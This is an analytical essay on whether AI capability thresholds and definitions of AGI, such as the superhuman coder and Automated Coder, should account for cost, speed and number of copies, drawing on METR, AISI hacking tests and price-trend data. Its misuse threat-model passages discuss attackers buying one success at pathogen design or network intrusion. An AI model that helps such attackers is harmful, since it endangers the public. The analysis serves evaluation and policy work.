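The elasticity is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. With square-root returns it is 0.5, so $7,000 of agent work would be worth $14,000. If returns diminished much faster and the elasticity were 0.1, the same $7,000 would be worth $70,000, because the first few dollars would have been extremely valuable. So the same bill could correspond to very different amounts of useful work. OpenAI's researchers may also overspend, since they presumably don't pay for the agents themselves.

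The success rates are more informative. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, in figures OpenAI published in November, agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen adds that they succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs models. A second or third attempt might complete some of the failed tasks, but Brown and colleagues' results suggest that many would fail again for the same reason.

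People also still did some of the work. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Under Amdahl's law, even an unlimited number of agents could make research at most ten times faster if people had to do a tenth of the work and the agents had to wait for them.

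### Where copies can replace ability

Extra copies are a good substitute for ability when a single copy sometimes succeeds, successes are easy to recognize, and the work divides into independent parts. Searching for software flaws and for proofs that a computer can check meets these conditions. Extra copies are a poor substitute in long chains of decisions, work that is hard to check, and tasks that require an idea or skill the model lacks. The table compares the effects of more copies and faster copies on several kinds of work.

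| Kind of work | 100 times as many copies | Copies 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A 2% chance per attempt, with a reliable checker | 87% chance of success | 87% chance of success |
| A task the model can never do | No success | No success |
| A job with a tenth of its steps in sequence | 9.2 times faster | 100 times faster |
| Research with square-root returns and enough chips | 10 times the progress | 100 times the progress |
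| Research limited by a fixed number of experiments | Little gain | Little gain |

A capability level that converted copies into ability at a single rate would therefore be wrong for most of these kinds of work. It would need a different rate for each kind, or would have to apply to only one.

Ignoring copies can also mislead an evaluator. If an agent has a 2% chance of completing a task on each attempt, it would fail all six attempts that METR usually makes 89% of the time, so METR would probably record that the agent couldn't do the task. An attacker who could afford 100 attempts and recognize a success would have an 87% chance of getting one.

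## The argument against: one costly run may be enough, and high costs may not last

People who would leave economics out of capability levels can point out that for some harms, an attacker needs to succeed only once, whatever the cost. They can also argue that a model that can do a task can usually do it cheaply. Even when it can't, the price tends to fall, so a warning issued only once the price is low may come too late.

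### Harms that need only one success

A criminal who sends fraudulent messages profits only if the average message brings in more than it costs, but someone who wants the design of one pathogen, or one way into a power company's control system, needs the AI system to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt costs 100,000 dollars and has a 10% chance of success. The attacker would pay an average of a million dollars for one success, which a government or a very rich group could afford. A capability level that counted only systems costing less than 1,000 dollars an attempt would miss this danger.

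Speed and the number of copies matter less here too. One copy may be enough, and the attacker can wait months for it to finish if nobody is trying to stop the attack.

An attacker may also be able to use the result many times. If an AI's search for a flaw in widely used software costs a million dollars, and the attacker exploits the flaw at 10,000 companies, the search costs 100 dollars per company. If the attacker publishes the method, everyone else gets it for free. Software makers can fix a flaw once they learn of it, but nobody can recall a pathogen design that is already on the internet.

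Inference scaling adds to this danger because it lets more models reach a dangerous result on a few tasks, as Ord points out. Ord's example is an actor who wants information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. This actor needs very good answers to a handful of questions and can pay for a great deal of reasoning on each. A model that is too expensive to run at scale could still be worth stealing for this purpose.

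Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference is worth three to ten times more training computation. A model trained with a hundredth of the computation would then need between 100 and about 15,000 times more inference to catch up. An answer that normally costs 10 cents would cost between 10 and 1,500 dollars. An attacker could pay that for one answer, but a business that needed a million would have to pay between 10 million and 1.5 billion dollars. If catching up takes an increase near the top of this range, the model may not manage it however much anyone spends, since Ord notes that the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

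The attacker also has to recognize a success, which is usually easy with a software exploit. But someone with a thousand candidate pathogen designs would need laboratory tests to find one that works, and the tests could cost far more than running the AI.

Price still affects how many people can try. If ten organizations could afford an attempt at 10 million dollars and 100,000 people could afford one at 1,000 dollars, that drop in price could make an attack much more likely, even if the model's ability stayed the same. A high price makes a single catastrophic success less likely, but it doesn't rule one out.

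The argument is a good reason not to define such a level with a low price limit, but evaluators should still state their test budgets, because they can't spend as much as the richest attackers.

### Whether a model that can do a task can do it cheaply

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed grading AI systems by comparing them with people who have limited time. Ngo defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task, with no time limit for the system. A one-hour AGI, for example, would beat experts who have an hour. Ngo also extends the idea to groups of people.

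Ngo suggests that a principled way to account for the AI's computation would be to ask what fraction of the world's computing power a task needs. But Ngo expects this to matter rarely, because the bottleneck is usually being able to do the task at all, and a system that can do it will almost always need only a negligible fraction of that power. One commenter on the post similarly argues that if GPT-4 can't answer a question about string theory in five minutes, it probably couldn't answer it in 1,000 years.

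A negligible share of the world's computing power can still cost a lot. If the world spent 500 billion dollars a year on running AI, a millionth of that would be 500,000 dollars. So Ngo's remark could be true of a task that most criminals couldn't afford. The remark is also about single tasks, not threats that require millions of copies working at once.

Recent hacking tests provide some support for Ngo. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, while two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed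 run. The costs and times below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even the median cost, $168, would pay for only a little over an hour of skilled human labor at METR's rate of $150 an hour. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing spends $168 about every half second. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a model could break in at these costs about four months after the release of one that always failed.

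Both Astra models cost around $10 to $11 per hour of running time, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

Real attacks would be harder for several reasons. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated security controls but no security team watching for and responding to attacks. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking into the network, though they had no login credentials.

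The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network has fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI built the network using many standard defensive practices and, unlike in its earlier ranges, didn't plant a weak route for the models to find.

Under these conditions, a real attack would probably cost more than $168. If defenders stopped nine attacks out of ten, each success would cost about $1,700, and an attacker without a foothold would also have to pay to get one. But many criminal groups could afford even several times that amount.

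Sol's failures are weaker evidence than they seem. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Chance could also have contributed, since a model that succeeds one time in five will fail twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. Sol may therefore have been able to break in if AISI had spent more, in which case cost was what limited it.

### A score that cost thousands of dollars per puzzle

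On ARC-AGI-1, a model reached a high score at great expense before others could do so cheaply. Each puzzle in the test gives a few examples of one colored grid changed into another, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for a preview version of OpenAI's o3.

With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% and cost about $20 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it used 172 times as much computation and scored 87.5%. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the larger run cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while ARC Prize later estimated $4,500. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

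| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | about $20 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $3,000 to $4,500 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |

In one year, the price of a score near 90% fell by a factor of about 260 to 390, from at least 600 times a person's fee to a little over twice that fee. A threshold that required a score of 85% for no more than $100 per puzzle would have excluded o3 in 2024 but included GPT-5.2 Pro a year later. Without the price limit, it would have included both.

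The o3 result is consistent with Ngo's exact words, because a few thousand dollars buys a negligible share of the world's computing power. But it shows that an AI system can become capable of a task long before using it for that task is worth the money.

The o3 preview gained its last 12 percentage points from much more inference on the same model, whereas the Astra models broke into the network because they were better at hacking than Sol. Cost probably matters most when an ability comes from much more inference, and less when it comes from better training.

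Prices may also have fallen faster on ARC-AGI-1 than they usually do. It had become one of the best-known AI tests by the end of 2025, so developers had good reason to train their models on similar puzzles.

### How fast a given ability becomes cheaper

Broader data also show steep price falls, but their size depends on what researchers measure. According to a summary by Gundlach and colleagues, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price per token for a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Gundlach and colleagues thought price per token was misleading for newer models, which often generate far more tokens before answering. If a model's price per token is half that of another but it uses ten times as many tokens, it costs five times as much to use.

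Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running a model on a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price per token that any provider charged. Their price data cover April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that improved on the score or cost of earlier ones.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
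|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the software repair data, which cover only 13 price points, are compatible with anything from a modest rise to a very steep fall. This uncertainty is a problem for thresholds because software repair is closer to hacking and AI research than the other two tests are.

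Prices fell fastest for the best performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price of achieving a score in the highest group fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest group. Capability thresholds usually concern abilities that only the best models have, so the faster rate may be more relevant.

Only a small part of the fall came from better chips. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms and assume a 30% yearly fall from hardware. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a similar rate, with the computing power a dollar buys doubling about every two years. Competition between companies seems to explain much of the rest.

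AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026, gives newer figures on hacking. It compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with models whose weights anyone can download. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

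The price of reliable success fell by a factor of 2.5 in one comparison and 45 in the other. These figures are too far apart to give a yearly trend, and companies may differ in how much profit they include in their prices. Tasks that both models always solve are also likely to be the easier ones. On a longer simulated attack, a run cost only $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, but V4-Pro didn't get nearly as far.

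### Why the newest abilities can cost more each year

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on each of their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the price of reaching a fixed score fell. They explain this with an example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times more of it, so the best available performance becomes ten times more expensive.

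Both trends can continue for years, because the cost of any given task can fall while the cost of the hardest task a model can do rises. In the invented example below, any given task becomes ten times cheaper each year, and each year's best model can do a harder task than the last one could. That harder task costs ten times as much as the previous year's hardest task did when it was new, while a person would charge only three times as much.

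| Task | Price for a person | AI price in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 dollars | 100 dollars | 10 dollars | 1 dollar | 10 cents |
| B | 1,500 dollars | Can't do it | 1,000 dollars | 100 dollars | 10 dollars |
| C | 4,500 dollars | Can't do it | Can't do it | 10,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |

The price of task A falls sharply, but the price of each year's hardest task rises from 100 dollars to 10,000. Task C at first costs more than twice what a person charges, but a year later it costs less than a quarter of what a person charges.

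It is less clear whether real agents are becoming more expensive compared with people. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the agent's time horizon by the hours a person would need for it. He took the costs from a METR chart of performance against spending, on which a human software engineer costs $120 an hour.

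OpenAI's o3 cost $40 per hour of human work at its cheapest, and $350 at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 on two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord treats as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, practical use will keep falling further behind the abilities that METR measures.

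These hourly figures are probably too high. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models seem to be estimates based on o1, an older model, and that the true costs could be several times lower. The calculation also uses the largest amount an agent may spend on any one task, even if that task is much longer than the agent's time horizon. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of two hours, but only because it completed some eight-hour tasks for 80 dollars each. Dividing 80 dollars by two hours gives 40 dollars an hour, but the eight-hour tasks cost only 10 dollars an hour.

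METR's records of individual runs suggest much lower costs. When agents succeeded at tasks close to their time horizons, they typically cost around 3% as much as a person, and this share hasn't risen with newer models. Successful runs may be cheaper than average, so 3% is probably too low for agents' work as a whole. Still, the evidence that top performance costs more in total is much stronger than the evidence that it costs more for each hour the work would take a person.

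Higher spending also explains some of the apparent progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast once they held the price fixed. Fixing the price made much less difference on mathematics and software repair. A capability level without a budget would therefore measure progress fairly accurately in some fields and exaggerate it in others.

The chip shortage of 2026 raises prices for old and new abilities alike. If it doubled the price of computing in a year, instead of letting it fall by 30%, and algorithms still became three times more efficient, a given result would cost a third less at the end of the year, a much slower fall than the recent trend. A shortage could matter more to someone who needs a million copies than to someone who needs one, since there may not be enough chips to rent at any reasonable price.

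### The time between possible and affordable

Ord argues that the first human-level AI systems may cost more to run than the people they could replace. If developers reached human level only by training larger models, the systems might cost much less than human labor from the first day. Companies could then run them at a large profit and spend it on chips to run more copies. If developers instead rely on extra inference, each tenfold increase could make the systems up to ten times more expensive to run, and hiring people might be cheaper for a while.

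During this period, developers could show the systems to policymakers, and researchers could use them for safety research, before they had transformed the economy. The length of the period depends on how expensive the systems are at first and how fast the price falls:

years until affordable = ln(starting price / affordable price) / ln(yearly fall in price)

The table applies this formula to an AI worker that initially costs ten times as much as a person, and to a $1 million attack when the attacker has only $10,000. The yearly rates are within the range Gundlach and colleagues found.

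| Yearly fall in price | AI worker becomes as cheap as a person | Attacker can afford the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 31-fold | 8 months | 16 months |

This delay is a strong reason for a warning level to ignore price. If a threshold requires AI to be as cheap as people, a company reaches it only at the end of the delay, after the best time to prepare has passed. Suppose the company needs a year to improve its defenses against theft. If costs fall tenfold each year, a threshold without a price limit would give the company just enough time, but with a threshold that requires equal cost, the defenses would be ready a year late.

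The delay may be short, or there may be none. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to break into Zero Energy, and it did so for less than the cost of three hours of skilled human labor. On ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, AI still cost about twice as much as people a year after o3's high score. High prices also protect less against some uses than others. A rich attacker who needs only one success can act without waiting for prices to fall, and a company might pay twice the human rate for AI researchers if they worked ten times as fast.

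Downloadable models can shorten the time for preparation too. *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that such models will probably have hacking abilities similar to the Astra models' by 2027. The warning relies on an estimate that downloadable models trail the best models by four to six months. AISI points out that this gap gives defenders with access to the best closed models a short time to prepare. Once a model has been downloaded, users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it.

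A threshold that covers abilities at any price gives an early warning, but a company may then have to restrict a model for years because of an attack that almost nobody can afford. If a personalized scam costs $10 to write, criminals can profit only at 10 cents, and the price falls tenfold each year, banks and police have about two years to prepare. They can work that out only if somebody has measured the price.

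## Definitions of advanced AI that include cost, speed or numbers, and those that do not

Researchers use terms such as "AGI" and "superhuman coder" for stages of AI progress, and many forecasts give dates for these stages. Some definitions cover only how well a system works, while others also limit its cost or require a certain speed or number of copies. Two people can therefore agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about when "AGI" will arrive.

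### Definitions based on ability

Before proposing their own levels, Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and similar ideas. Few mention speed or money. Mark Gubrud, who introduced the term in 1997, described AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it doesn't consider the price of the AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Because that test sets a budget, an AI that had to pay for its own computing would need to be fairly cheap to run.

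Morris and colleagues' levels do not include price, speed or number of copies. This follows from their principle of rating a system's potential rather than its deployment, because deployment also depends on legal, social and ethical obstacles. They would accept a definition based on whether AI could replace workers, but not one based on how many workers it has already replaced.

This is a good reason to leave out deployment, but it doesn't clearly rule out cost. An evaluator can measure the cost of a job before anyone deploys the system, and a system that costs a thousand times as much as a worker can hardly replace that worker. The number of copies fits the principle less well because it depends on how many chips the owner has.

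Ngo's definition in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* includes a number of people, not of AI copies. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. For example, a (one month, 100)-AGI would outdo any 100 people working together for a month. Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

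This definition doesn't limit the AI's side of the comparison. Ngo sets aside how many copies run and for how long, expecting this to matter rarely. A system would still qualify if it took ten years or needed a million copies to outdo the 100 people. The size of the human group affects how hard the task is, but it doesn't measure how much work the AI could do in a month.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, counts speed. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores systems on ten broad abilities taken from research on human intelligence. Speed is one of the ten and makes up 10% of the score, so a system that failed every speed test could still score 90%. The speed tests cover simple tasks, such as reading, writing and reacting, so a system that passed them all might still take weeks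 to finish a long project.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't count affordability in their AGI score. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people.

### Definitions that add cost or copies

In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, which they defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. A definition can therefore include cost and still describe potential, as Morris and colleagues want definitions to do.

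A saving of a single cent would satisfy "more cheaply", but the requirement is still demanding because it applies to every task, including those that people do for very low wages. The definition doesn't specify how many machines must be able to run.

The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. According to the *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the median answer was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. Cost can't explain the 69-year gap, since both questions required machines to be cheaper. The group thinks most experts haven't thought much about when AGI will arrive, so the dates may be better evidence about how people respond to wording than about AI.

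Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, used a similar cost requirement for an essay contest in 2023. It defined AGI as something that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) calls this "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from AGI that is too expensive or too limited to transform the economy.

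Amodei's 2024 definition of "powerful AI" includes the number of copies and their speed, but not their cost. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work on its own for days or weeks. The computing resources used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. With the same number of copies, a system at the top of that speed range could do ten times as much work as one at the bottom.

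It isn't clear whether the millions of copies are a requirement or a prediction based on the size of companies' clusters. If a company built a system with all the other properties but could run only 50,000 copies, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was powerful AI.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes as a milestone a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. No single copy could reach the milestone. It has no fixed price, speed or number of chips, but the population would have to be large and efficient enough to keep producing its own chips and electricity.

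Cotra also describes stages in automating AI research and the industries that produce AI. In the last stage, "supremacy", people's work is no longer worth the cost of feeding them and the trouble of dealing with them. This definition depends on cost too, although Cotra doesn't give a figure.

### What a superhuman coder requires

The "superhuman coder" in the AI 2027 scenario has much more exact requirements. According to *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the AI system as it has human research engineers. On average, each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include programming experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

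A company with 500 research engineers would need to be able to run 15,000 agents. In an hour, the agents would do 15,000 × 30 = 450,000 hours of the best engineer's work. If they ran around the clock, they would do as much work in a week as about 1.9 million such engineers working 40 hours each.

The definition doesn't state a price, but the 5% limit implies one. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending close to 40 billion dollars a year on computing and infrastructure in late 2026. For a company with that budget and 500 research engineers, the calculation is:

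- 5% of the budget is 2 billion dollars a year.
- Each of the 15,000 agents may cost about 133,000 dollars a year, or 15 dollars per hour of running time.
- Each hour of the best engineer's work may cost about 51 cents.

METR's rate for skilled human labor, 150 dollars an hour, is about 300 times the limit of roughly 50 cents. If the company had only 4 billion dollars a year for computing, the limit would be 5 cents per hour of work. The same model could therefore count as a superhuman coder at one company but not at another.

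The result also depends on the size of the staff. If the company dismissed 400 of its 500 engineers, it would need only 3,000 agents, and a model that had narrowly failed the test might pass without any change to the model. Hiring 500 more engineers would make the test harder to pass.

Making agents fast enough may be harder than running enough of them. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour of human work on METR's software tasks. To do 30 hours of such work in one hour, an agent would have to generate about 830 to 8,300 tokens per second. The fast arrangement in Dean's example generates 1,350 per second, which would be too slow for an agent near the top of this range. All 15,000 agents together would need 12.5 million to 125 million tokens per second, less than the roughly 220 million per second that OpenAI's models were already generating in October 2025.

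Lifland and Jurkovic measure how long the task takes, not how fast the agent generates tokens, so a slow agent could still meet the requirement by using fewer tokens or dividing the task among helpers.

They chose 5% because it is roughly the share they expect companies to spend on automated research when the first superhuman coder arrives. The limit is therefore realistic for their scenario, but it isn't based on how much labor would be dangerous. A company willing to spend 20% could run four times as many agents.

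### How much time the cost and speed requirements add

Lifland and Jurkovic's more detailed forecast starts when AI does about as well as the best humans on RE-Bench, the set of AI research engineering tasks. They then estimate how long AI will take to acquire each remaining ability, such as working in large codebases or without clear feedback. One of the last steps is going from matching human cost and speed to running 30 times as many agents, working 30 times as fast.

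| Forecaster | Median time for the cost and speed step | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6.9 months | 1 to 48 months |
| Jurkovic | 6 months | 1 to 36 months |
| Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch | 13.5 months | 4.5 to 36 months |

These are months of progress at the pace of 2024, so the step would take less time if AI had already sped up research. Cost and speed account for 16 to 18% of the sum of the medians for all the steps. The upper ends of the intervals matter more, since an AI system might be able to do all the coding for three or four years before it counted as a superhuman coder.

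Much of the uncertainty is about whether cost and speed improve together. If a model becomes 30 times cheaper because it finishes each task in a thirtieth of the time, one 30-fold improvement meets both requirements. If prices fall 50-fold a year, that takes about ten and a half months. If cost and speed have to improve separately, the total improvement needed is 900-fold (30 × 30), which takes about three years at 10-fold a year.

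The starting price is also uncertain. In 2025 agents were on average about 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on METR's tasks, and about five times as fast. But Jurkovic's best guess was that the cost of the first systems with the necessary skills would have to fall 10- to 100-fold before they were cheaper than a human engineer. Jurkovic also thought it plausible that developers would keep costs low throughout, so that even the first such systems would be cheap.

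The forecast also includes cost at its starting point. An AI system's RE-Bench result counts only if the computing it uses costs no more than a human's wages for the same task. The forecasters start counting the months to the much stricter limit only after AI has met this one.

### From superhuman coder to Automated Coder

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, replaced the superhuman coder with the "Automated Coder" as its main coding milestone. An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff. Working alone and using 5% of the company's computing power, it must be as productive as the human coders would be without any AI.

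For the company with 500 engineers, AI now has to match the work of those 500 people at their actual skill levels. The older milestone, with the same 5% limit, required the work of 450,000 people as good as the best of them, which is 900 times as much even before counting the difference in skill.

The project says little about why it made the change, except that the new milestone has a weaker efficiency requirement and seems more appropriate. One likely advantage is that it separates AI being able to do all the coding from a company having a vast amount of AI labor, which the old definition combined. In the project's newer model, which calculates the effect of extra coding labor separately, more labor helps less and less as the supply of chips for experiments becomes the bottleneck. If that is right, the 900-fold increase is a poor choice for a turning point.

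AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a company as having an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Cost matters under this definition because the company would consider it when choosing, but the AI doesn't have to be cheaper than the engineers. If AI cost three times as much but produced ten times as much useful software, the company might well keep the AI.

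AI Futures Project kept this wording in a 2026 update and began using coding speedups to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, estimated that AI was making engineers at AI companies about twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20-fold. He also estimated that the gain from AI, measured as the speedup minus one, was doubling every five months. To reach a 20-fold speedup, the gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that is spring 2028.

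The starting figure is quite uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for the current speedup, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, which is probably too high. In the full model, the speedup needed for an Automated Coder is 32-fold, not 20-fold.

The same update calls the superhuman coder "somewhat stronger" than the Automated Coder. This seemingly mild description of a 900-fold difference makes sense if cost and speed improve quickly once AI can do the work. Comparing the group's forecasts still requires checking which milestone each date refers to. In early 2026, for example, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and neither date is a forecast for the superhuman coder.

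The project's other milestones in the December 2025 model also have computing limits. A "superhuman AI researcher" must match the best human researcher's judgment about which experiments to run using 1% of the company's computing power, and must also qualify as an Automated Coder using 5%. Coding gets the larger share because people currently spend more time on it than on choosing experiments. An earlier version of this milestone also required 30 times the speed and numbers, but the project has dropped that requirement.

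The definition of "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, includes a nationwide limit on computing power. A TED-AI must match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, it must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, since there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any 10% of them at a time with half of the country's AI computing power.

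### The definitions compared

In the table, a dash means that the definition sets no requirement.

| Definition | Ability | Cost | Speed | Copies | Whose computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | A percentile of skilled adults | – | – | – | – |
| (t,n)-AGI | Better than n people with time t | – | – | – | – |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | A well-educated adult | – | 10% of the score, on simple tasks | – | – |
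| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, better than workers | Less than workers | – | – | – |
| Transformative AGI | Nearly all valuable tasks | Roughly human cost or less | Quick to train | Enough for wide use | – |
| Powerful AI | Above Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields | – | 10 to 100 times human | Millions | The resources used for training |
| Self-sufficient AI | Survives and grows without people | Must support itself | – | A whole population | Its own |
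| Superhuman coder | The company's best engineer | Set by the computing limit | 30 times the best engineer | 30 per research engineer | 5% of the company's |
| Automated Coder (2025) | The company's coding staff | Set by the computing limit | Enough to match the staff's output | Enough to match the staff's output | 5% of the company's |
| TED-AI | Top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Set by the computing limit | Enough to do the jobs | Enough for any 10% of US remote jobs | Half of the United States' |

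Suppose a system can do every task as well as the best experts, but takes three weeks and $50,000 to do work that takes a person one week. It could be an "Exceptional" AGI on Morris and colleagues' scale. It wouldn't count as high-level machine intelligence, because most people would do the same work for far less. It also wouldn't count as a superhuman coder at any company, because it is slower than a person.

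The definitions that require many copies mostly set a limit on computing power instead of money. They don't need a dollar figure that must be updated as prices change, but whether the milestone has been reached then depends on who owns the chips. Company safety frameworks have a similar problem because they often describe AI research ability relative to the company's own staff or rate of progress.

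### How a cost requirement can decide a forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. The least likely step, at 16%, was that running the AI would cost less than $25 for each hour of human work.

The table shows what happens to their estimate without some of the steps.

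| Steps included | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| All ten | 0.4% |
| All except the 25-dollar limit | 2.5% |
| Also without cheap robots or a massive expansion of chip and power production | 9% |

The last figure is for AI that has the necessary algorithms, can learn quickly, and isn't held back by war, regulation or other disruptions. It is about 23 times the headline figure, but this is only a rough guide because removing a step could change the probabilities of the others. Most of the difference comes from the headline figure's requirement that AI be cheap, able to do physical work and available on a huge scale.

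A cost requirement doesn't have to produce a low forecast. The contest's judges used the same definition and gave probabilities of about 10 to 45%. The forecast also depends on how expensive the forecaster expects AI to be, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected it to be extremely expensive.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from the human brain, which they think performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. Other researchers had suggested figures as low as 10^15, but they argue that a real neuron is about a thousand times as complex as those estimates assume, and that it computes even when it doesn't fire. In 2023, a dollar an hour bought about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so matching the brain would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. They round this to $1 million, which is 40,000 times their limit of $25 an hour.

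They expected chips to become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective, so most of the improvement would have to come from AI that needs much less computation than a brain. They thought there was an 80% chance that AGI would need between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times as much computation as the brain. Combining these estimates gave them 16%.

So far, this step looks far too pessimistic for work done at a computer. Kimi K2.6 needs about 64 billion operations per token. Even if it used a million tokens for each hour of human work, the top of the range for GPT-5, it would need only about 2 × 10^13 operations per second to keep up with a person. The low end of the estimate for the brain is more than five million times higher. METR's figure for successful agents, around 3% of human cost, also suggests the step is too pessimistic, since 3% of 150 dollars an hour is 4.50 dollars.

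Measuring hardware only by operations per dollar can understate its progress. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

But the cost step is about AI that can do nearly all valuable work, which today's models can't do. Such AI might need much more computation, and the newest abilities are often the most expensive. The 25 dollars also has to cover a share of the training cost and, for physical jobs, a robot. The 16% estimate could still prove reasonable for plumbing or nursing, even though it was much too low for programming.

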